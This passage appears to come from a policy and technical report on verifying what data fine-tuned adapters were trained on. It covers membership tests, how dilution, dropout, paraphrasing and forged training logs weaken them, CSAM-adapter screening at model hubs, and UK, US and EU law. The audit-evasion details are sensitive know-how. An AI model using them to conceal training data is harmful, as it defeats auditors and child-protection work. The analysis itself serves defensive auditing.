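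Dilution does more damage to methods that compare activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on false claims mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. The trace shrank in all three. With enough web text, none of the investigating agents averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. But dilution also made the models learn the false claims less well, especially the model whose trace disappeared most quickly.

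Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated text to make test models more like real fine-tunes, not to hide data. Developers often do the same to preserve a model's general abilities, so a missing trace is no sign of concealment. Tests that look for something specific may be less affected by dilution. For instance, the invisible planted marks described earlier did not become consistently harder to detect when researchers added unmarked documents.

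### Training methods that leak less

Some standard training techniques also weaken membership tests. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, so that the model can't rely too heavily on a few connections, and weight decay discourages large weights. Trainers use both to reduce overfitting. Ran and colleagues measured how these and other choices affected the best of their membership tests on Llama-2 adapters:

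| Training method | AG News | OpenAssistant | MedQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Weight decay | 0.763–0.766 | 0.721–0.723 | 0.775–0.778 |
| Base model stored at 4 bits | 0.735 | 0.695 | 0.751 |
| Heavy dropout | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| Up and gate layers left out | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| Differential privacy (weakest tested) | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 |

Weight decay made almost no difference. Dropout lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 and hardly affected the model's quality. A trainer could easily choose dropout without thinking about auditors. Storing the base model at low precision, which people do to save memory, lowered the AUC slightly.

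The drop from 0.765 to 0.610 matters most to someone with a single record. Under the normal-curve assumption, the share of training records found at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from about 10% to 3%. A newspaper could compensate by pooling more articles. The gap between used and unused records shrinks from 1.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, so a dataset test would need nearly seven times as many records for the same certainty. An archive of 50,000 articles could supply them, provided the held-out set matches.

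Differential privacy reduced every test to near guessing, even with a guarantee so weak that the theoretical ceiling described earlier would rule out almost nothing. The practical protection was therefore much stronger than the guarantee. But even at that setting, the loss on held-out text rose by 4% to 15%. Training with differential privacy also took 7 to 31 times as long, and Ran and colleagues consider differential privacy impractical for real use.

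An auditor usually can't tell from the adapter file whether the trainer used dropout. If the trainer did, comparison models trained without it would show a larger gap between used and unused records than the suspect adapter could, and the auditor might mistake the adapter's weak signal for evidence that the trainer didn't use the records.

Ran and colleagues tested each technique separately, so their results don't show what happens when a trainer combines several. They also tried two methods that train even fewer weights than LoRA. On the news data, the best AUCs for these methods were 0.546 and 0.551, so an auditor can expect membership tests on such files to do little better than guessing.

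### Rewritten text

A trainer can also have a language model paraphrase a document, then train on the paraphrase. Most membership tests look for signs that a model was trained on a particular sequence of words, so they can miss the original document.

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on other versions of news articles but not on the articles themselves, then tested for the originals. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, a loss test flagged 88% of the originals as training data when the model had trained on near-copies, such as the same agency story in another newspaper, but only 10% when it had trained on paraphrases.

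A publisher checking whether someone used its reporting would detect that use 10% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. The models in this test had trained on each text only once, and heavier fine-tuning made paraphrases easier to detect. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) also found that membership tests weaken when the training text was paraphrased, and concludes that such tests alone cannot settle a copyright claim.

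The near-copies cause the opposite problem, and nobody has to be hiding anything. A publisher that accuses a trainer of copying its article may be wrong if the trainer used only another newspaper's version. The likelihood-ratio attack made this mistake for 99.7% of the articles, even with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%. Liu and colleagues calculate the overall rate as

FPR = (1 − π) · FPR(no near-copy used) + π · FPR(near-copy used)

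where π is the share of the unused articles for which the trainer used a near-copy. If π is 20%, the rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 99.7%, or about 21%.

Adapters have the same problem, though less severely. On adapters for Qwen3.5-2B, a loss test calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate flagged 37% of articles that were not in the training data but had less similar near-copies there. Removing duplicates before training doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers ran a standard deduplication filter and retrained, the near-copies it missed still caused false-positive rates of 92% to 99%.

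The exact wording does leave some trace of its own. In a test on Wikipedia passages, an auditor who knew that a near-copy was in the training data could tell almost perfectly whether the passage itself was there too. An outside auditor rarely knows whether the data contains a near-copy, so Liu and colleagues recommend claiming only that the trainer used the text or something close to it.

Detecting the rewriting itself is a newer idea. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Refinement Provenance Inference*, start with a record that the trainer is known to have used and ask whether its prompt was the original or a version polished by a language model. Developers often polish prompts to make them clearer. The method has three steps:

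1. Fine-tune a comparison model on a known mixture of original and polished prompts, from the same base model as the suspect.
2. For each record, measure how probable the model finds the correct answer, how highly it ranks the answer's tokens, and how much both have changed from the base model. Train a classifier on these measurements.
3. Take the same measurements from the suspect model and apply the classifier.

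On LoRA fine-tunes for school mathematics and programming, the AUC was between 0.62 and 0.71, and the method found 13% to 22% of the polished prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The programming set, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, too few to measure a 1% rate reliably. The signal doesn't seem to depend on which language model did the polishing, since the AUC was still 0.63 to 0.68 when different language models polished the prompts for the comparison and suspect models.

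A false positive here is an original prompt that the method labels as polished, so the 1% rate doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly implicate a trainer who never used the data. The classifier would label even an unused record as either original or polished. Yin and colleagues also left the answers unchanged, which makes this an easier case than a trainer who rewrites whole documents. The method would be most useful for checking the account of a trainer who admits using a dataset but denies rewriting it.

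### Results by method

The last column lists gaps in the studies described in this section.

| Method | Change tested | Effect | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-weight classifier | Equal layer norms | AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.832 | Other changes to the weights |
| Gaussian probing | Equal layer norms | No loss (0.924 before, 0.943 after) | Other changes to the weights; altered CSAM adapters |
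| u₁ | Rescaling, lower precision, noise | AUC stayed at 0.971 or higher | Real CSAM adapters; the effect of the two withheld techniques is unpublished |
| u₁ | Subject hidden behind a trigger | AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.83 | Sexual content |
| u₁ | Faces reduced to 5–10% of images | AUC of 0.80–0.88 | Sexual content |
| Activation differences | Unrelated text mixed in | Most of the trace disappeared | Models above 2 billion parameters |
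| Membership tests | Dropout | Best AUC fell by up to 0.154 | Several techniques combined |
| Membership tests | Weight decay | Change of less than 0.01 | Several techniques combined |
| Membership tests | Differential privacy | AUC near 0.5 | Several techniques combined |
| Membership test using loss | Training on paraphrases only | 10% flagged at a nominal 5% false-positive rate | Synthetic records with no single original |
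| Detection of polished prompts | Prompts rewritten by a language model | AUC of 0.62–0.71 | Rewritten answers; records that may not have been used |

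## What hubs and regulators can verify

A hub, a police force and a regulator can learn different things from the same adapter, because they hold different material and the law permits them different tests. A hub usually has only the file and whatever the uploader wrote about it. The police may have the images a suspect used for training, and a regulator can sometimes demand training records.

### Checks on the file alone

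Hugging Face and CivitAI both ban sexual content involving children. Hugging Face also scans uploads for malware, unsafe code in pickle files (a Python format that can run commands when opened) and passwords that uploaders left in by mistake. These scans don't test what the model learned, so they wouldn't detect an adapter trained on abuse images. Hugging Face encourages uploaders to name their datasets on a model card, but accepts models without one.

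Africa and colleagues say that public hubs typically moderate adapters with model cards, tags, user reports and inspection of outputs, and do not list screening of weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues believe their method, published in 2026, is the first that could screen uploads for CSAM at a hub's scale without generating anything, so any adoption would be very recent.

The number of new adapters limits how much a hub can review by hand. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a report that CivitAI's users train hundreds of thousands of them in a single month. At 200,000 a month, reviewing each file for one minute would take about 3,300 hours, or the full-time work of some 21 people.

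Hubs can automate checks on the pictures that accompany an adapter. Hash matching computes a short fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) offers small businesses a tool for this, described in its *Image Intercept*. The IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, extended its hash-matching rules to more sites in November 2026. Hash matching would catch an uploader who posted a known abuse image as a sample. It can't reveal what an adapter was trained on, because the adapter file contains weights and no pictures. A hub can also fingerprint an adapter it has removed and block exact copies, but if it uses an ordinary file hash, changing a single number in the file defeats the block.

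Some hubs hold the training data. CivitAI runs a service that trains adapters for its users, who upload their pictures to its servers. The hub can check the datasets for those adapters directly instead of inferring their contents from the weights. Uploaders who want to hide their data would presumably train on their own computers.

### Why a test can be a crime

In the UK, it is a crime to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, so anyone who runs an adapter to check whether it can produce them makes an illegal image if it does. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament says that companies are legally blocked from testing models for this ability, or face significant legal risk if they do. It says that developers therefore can't tell when their safeguards fail.

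Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The Secretary of State must then authorise each tester, and can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation. The defence can cover investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which would include examining weights. It can also cover testing whether anyone could use the technology that way, which would include generating images.

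Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but that only gave the minister the power to make regulations. A hub that generated test images would still be breaking the law unless regulations were in place and it held an authorisation. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as the kinds of body that ministers could authorise, and nothing in the section excludes hubs.

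In the United States, legality depends on the image and on where the tester keeps it. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that a federal obscenity statute, section 1466A, expressly covers computer-generated images of minors. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on virtual images in 2002, so Congress limited the new one to legally obscene images.

In October 2026 a federal appeals court narrowed the law further, holding in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated abuse images that depict no real person and never leave the home (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*). The judge seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents.

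The ruling is little help to a hub because it concerns possession in a home. A hub's tester would be working on a company's servers and would have to make the images, not just possess them. The tester also can't know in advance whether an adapter will produce the face of a real child, and some makers train adapters to do that.

A few states have tried to protect testers. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but a state exemption doesn't protect testers from federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher interviewed for the article, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for companies that test their own models. In a New York Times op-ed quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that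 current law doesn't distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which deters companies from testing.

Weight-based methods avoid most of this problem because they never produce a picture. But the hub still has to hold the suspect file, which may itself be illegal under the new British law.

### When the adapter itself is illegal

Until 2026, UK law had no offence aimed at adapters. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that models fine-tuned to generate child sexual abuse images were "not currently illegal", even though the images were. Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. A generator is any thing made or adapted for creating such images or helping to create them. "Thing" includes programs and electronic information, so the definition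 covers an adapter of a few megabytes.

Parliament has passed the offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but ministers must make separate regulations to bring it into force. The official text still marked the section as not in force in late August 2026.

The offence depends on what the adapter is for, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove what data the trainer used. The factsheet describes some offenders who train models on large collections of abuse images and others who train on the likeness of one child, which may require only ordinary family photographs. A test that correctly found no abuse images in the training data would therefore not show that the adapter is legal. Abuse images in the training data would be strong evidence of the adapter's purpose, and the trainer would probably also have committed the older offence of possessing them.

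The Act protects hubs and other defendants in different ways:

- Someone charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect.
- An internet service that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was when the user provided it, and removes it promptly once it knows.
- Anyone has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

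Suppose a hub screens its uploads with a test like the one in the earlier example, where about one flag in 43 is correct. A flag arguably gives the hub cause to suspect that an adapter is a generator, but doesn't establish that it is one. The hub could then lose the first protection and keep the second. Until courts decide how much evidence amounts to knowledge, a hub that screens has to justify every flagged file it leaves online, while a hub that never screens can simply argue that it knew nothing. This gives hubs a reason not to screen, even though the law is meant to reduce the number of generators online.

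The third protection should help a hub that quarantines flagged files while it investigates, or a laboratory that keeps known CSAM adapters to train a classifier. But it applies only to the generator offence. Anyone who ran the adapters and produced images would need a defence to the separate offence of making those images.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, creates a related offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool for producing fake intimate images of a person, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker intended the tool for this use. An adapter's name and sample pictures may be better evidence of that than any test of its weights. A maker has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the subject's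 consent. Possession alone is not an offence under this section, so a hub can examine such a file with less legal risk. The Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, on 15 October 2026.

Other countries have different laws, and a hub may be subject to several at once. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) argues that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to criminal liability for what users make with it, although they can reduce the risk. A hub can also leave a market, as CivitAI did when it blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025, citing the burden of the Online Safety Act, which regulates sites where users share content.

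### Reference material

The police can make comparisons that a hub can't. The UK's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of unique files from police investigations. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, officers can scan a phone or laptop for these files in about 15 seconds. The scan finds exact copies of known files, so it would miss new images. It would also miss an adapter trained on known images, for the same reason that a hub's hash matching misses it.

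With the images themselves, however, police could run the membership and dataset tests described earlier, including those that never generate a picture. It would be hard to assemble a held-out set of images that the trainer had not used. Abuse images circulate for years, so an image that police first recorded after the adapter's upload may have reached the trainer before it. The safest comparison images would be similar ones that police had seized from an offender who had never shared them, but there may be few of these.

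A likeness test needs only pictures of the victim, which need not show abuse. The factsheet mentions a webpage that linked to models made to resemble 128 named victims. Investigators could compare each adapter with pictures of every victim, but at the 5.2% false-positive rate measured on celebrities, this would produce about seven false matches per adapter. The test would be more useful for checking a particular suspicion, such as one raised by a name in the adapter file.

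Permission to hold offending adapters matters as much as permission to hold images, because a classifier has to learn from genuine cases. Once section 72 is in force, only the intelligence agencies, Ofcom and its helpers, authorised testers, and people who can prove a crime-prevention purpose will be able to hold such adapters safely in the UK. Most university laboratories will want an authorisation rather than rely on proving that purpose. Harmless stand-ins, like the adapters that Africa and colleagues trained, need no permission.

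Rights holders are better placed than hubs or hotlines to test for their own data. A publisher or hospital can lawfully keep its own records, hold some back for comparison, and may have planted marks before publication. It can also download a public adapter and test it without anyone's permission. However, it can't make the uploader answer questions without going to court. A hub could help by accepting the rights holder's test result as grounds for questioning the uploader, if the rights holder disclosed its held-out set and every test it had tried.

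### Duties to disclose training data

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary follows a European Commission template and covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but doesn't list individual works. A rights holder could use it to decide whether to run a test, but not to establish whether the developer used a particular article.

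Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Very few adapters come anywhere near this threshold. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. Suppose a hobbyist trains on 10,000 records of 300 tokens, three times over, starting from a model with 8 billion parameters:

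6 × 8 billion × 9 million ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁷ calculations

The base version of Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³, and the hobbyist would need about 560,000 times as much training to reach it. A threshold based on computing power makes sense for rules about a model's general abilities, but it has no connection to whether the data was lawful, since training on a few dozen abuse images takes almost no computing power.

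California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. A "developer" can be an individual, and the term includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. The law gives fine-tuning as an example, so it could apply to a hobbyist who publishes an adapter for Californians to download, although a court might decide that a small adapter isn't a substantial modification. The law sets no penalty of its own, and nobody has to check the documentation before publication.

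| Rule | Does it reach a hobbyist's adapter? | What it gives an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence, CSA image-generators | Yes, once in force | No disclosure, but grounds for a police investigation |
| UK offence, fake intimate images | Yes, since June 2026 | No disclosure, but grounds for a police investigation |
| EU training summary | Almost never | A broad account of the base model's data |
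| California's AB 2013 | Arguably | The uploader's own description |

None of these rules lets a hub verify what data an anonymous upload was trained on. After trying dataset tests on real models, Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that transparent records remain the most reliable basis for claims about benchmark data and that statistical tests should supplement them. But this advice depends on the records being true. If an uploader names a dataset, an auditor can at least retrain on it and see whether the result contradicts the claim.

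### Proving which data made the weights

An uploader could support a disclosure with evidence that the named data produced the file. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this a proof of training data. Like the proof of learning described earlier, it relies on a log of batches and saved checkpoints that a verifier can check by recomputing training steps.

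Repeating a large model's full training run takes a lot of compute, so a verifier might repeat only some segments. If a log has 100 segments and the trainer forged five to hide abuse images, a verifier that repeats ten at random has about a 42% chance of choosing at least one forged segment. Training an adapter takes less compute, so the verifier can repeat all 100. Restarting from each saved checkpoint also keeps ordinary differences between machines from building up over the run.

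A check that needs less compute relies on models' tendency to memorize recent training data. If the log lists a batch just before a checkpoint, the checkpoint should predict that batch unusually well. This can expose a trainer who lists data the model never used, but it is much less effective against one who omits a few records, which is the case that concerns hubs.

The verifier must also check what weights the run started from. Otherwise, an uploader could train an adapter on prohibited images, continue training it on landscapes, and provide an honest log of only the second stage. A simple precaution for LoRA is for the trainer to start the matrix B at zero and generate A from a random seed that the verifier chooses. The verifier can then confirm that the run started from the public base model with nothing already learned.

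Even a perfect recomputation shows only that the listed data produced the weights. Someone still has to examine the data, and a hub can't lawfully receive it if it includes abuse images. A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check that a dataset produced the weights without seeing the data. The trainer commits to a dataset by publishing its fingerprint, then generates a proof that training on the data with that fingerprint produced the weights.

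The trainer does almost all the computation in a zero-knowledge proof of training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters took 15 minutes, while checking the finished proof took 130 milliseconds. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days, and the base models behind popular adapters have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters.

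The proof would also have to show that the hidden dataset is acceptable. A trainer could prove that none of its images is on a list of known abuse images, but new images wouldn't be on the list. A proof that every image passes an automatic classifier would carry over the classifier's errors.

An anonymous uploader has little reason to supply training logs, checkpoints or data. Someone who used prohibited data would be providing evidence against themselves. An honest hobbyist has usually deleted any checkpoints the software saved, and may not want to send strangers training data such as family photographs. A hub could require logs for publication, but many people would upload elsewhere. Checking these records is more practical for companies that want a verified label, or for a hub's own training service, which can record the run as it happens.

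### How evidence about models has fared in cases

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models because of the data used to build them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with data its app had collected from children without parental consent. The FTC based both cases on how the companies had collected and used data, not on an analysis of the models. Both companies settled, so no court tested the evidence.

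A deletion order works when a known company controls the model. If thousands of people have already downloaded an adapter, an order against its maker doesn't remove their copies.

European courts have considered whether the weights themselves contain copies of protected works. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine songs. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and found that the models had memorised the lyrics. It reasoned that they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and it held that storing them in the weights was a form of copying. The judgment was open to appeal.

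A week earlier, the High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge held that it was not, because the weights don't store or reproduce the works, even though training had involved copying them. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty won a limited victory on trade marks, because early versions of the model sometimes produced pictures with its watermarks. In December 2025, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

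The two cases involved different laws and different kinds of evidence, so they conflict less directly than the headlines suggested. The Munich court had word-for-word output from a model that could repeat whole verses, while Getty's main argument didn't depend on showing that the model could reproduce a particular photograph. Someone accusing the maker of an adapter could therefore persuade a court with a long verbatim match, but proof that a record was in the training data may not establish that the adapter file contains a copy of it.

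No statistical membership test decided any of these cases. The FTC had evidence of the companies' conduct, and in both copyright cases, whether protected works were used in training was not the hard question. An accuser with only a p-value and an anonymous file would be asking a court to do something new. The British generator offence depends on an adapter's purpose, not on whether the weights contain an image, so it avoids the argument about copies.

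### Matching the response to the evidence

Suriyakumar and colleagues want hubs to check files before release because removal afterwards comes too late. People copy adapters, combine them with others and share them privately, often before anyone reports a problem. Holding a flagged upload for two days before clearing it only delays an innocent uploader, but a hub that publishes a CSAM adapter for two days can never recall the copies. This difference in harm justifies a hold on much weaker evidence than a ban would need.

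Acting on a flag alone is risky because most flags may be wrong. In the earlier example, only 100 of the 4,306 flagged adapters were CSAM adapters. Banning every uploader would punish thousands of innocent people, and reporting them to the police would link their names to one of the most serious accusations a person can face. Because errors can cluster by maker, some of those people would be accused again with every upload.

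False reports also take investigators' time away from children who need help. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that the US clearinghouse for CSAM reports received 67,000 about AI-generated material in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. A single hub that forwarded every flag could add thousands more, nearly all of them false.

A reasonable policy would let the response grow with the evidence:

| Evidence | Response it can support |
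|---|---|
| One statistical flag | Hold the file for human review |
| A flag that review can't explain | Ask for training records |
| A flag plus independent evidence, such as captions in the file or a suspicious upload history | Refuse or delist the adapter |
| A known abuse image, or a finding by an authorised tester | Remove the adapter and refer it to the authorities |
| A seized dataset or training log that links a person to the adapter | Prosecution |

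Human review is feasible at this scale. Reviewing 4,306 flagged adapters at ten minutes each would take about 720 hours. The reviewer would look at the description, sample images, file header and the uploader's other work, without running the adapter. Many files will remain ambiguous after this review.

The hub can then ask what the uploader trained on. A good answer could clear the file quickly, especially if the uploader can supply a lawful dataset that roughly reproduces the adapter. A missing answer is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since most hobbyists keep poor records. It may still be enough reason to decline to host the file, because a hub can set its own conditions and doesn't have to prove an offence to apply them. If it declines, the hub should tell the uploader that it couldn't verify the file, without accusing them of using abuse images, and offer an appeal.

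A hub that finds a known abuse image should refer it without waiting for a second opinion. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act* describes regulations, now in force, that require certain services to report child sexual exploitation and abuse content they detect to the UK's National Crime Agency. It is much less clear that an adapter with a high score counts as detected content, so referring one requires more care. Having a hotline or authorised tester examine flagged adapters would be a sensible intermediate step, because it could run tests that a hub can't and pass on only the cases those tests support.

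A prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt and connect the file to a person. A score computed from the weights might, with other evidence, help justify a search of the suspect's devices. If the search finds the training images, police can match the known ones within seconds and may also recover captions, logs and earlier versions of the adapter. The prosecution can rely on that evidence and may not need the score. If the search finds nothing, the score should not be enough to convict anyone, because the test flags 4% of innocent adapters.
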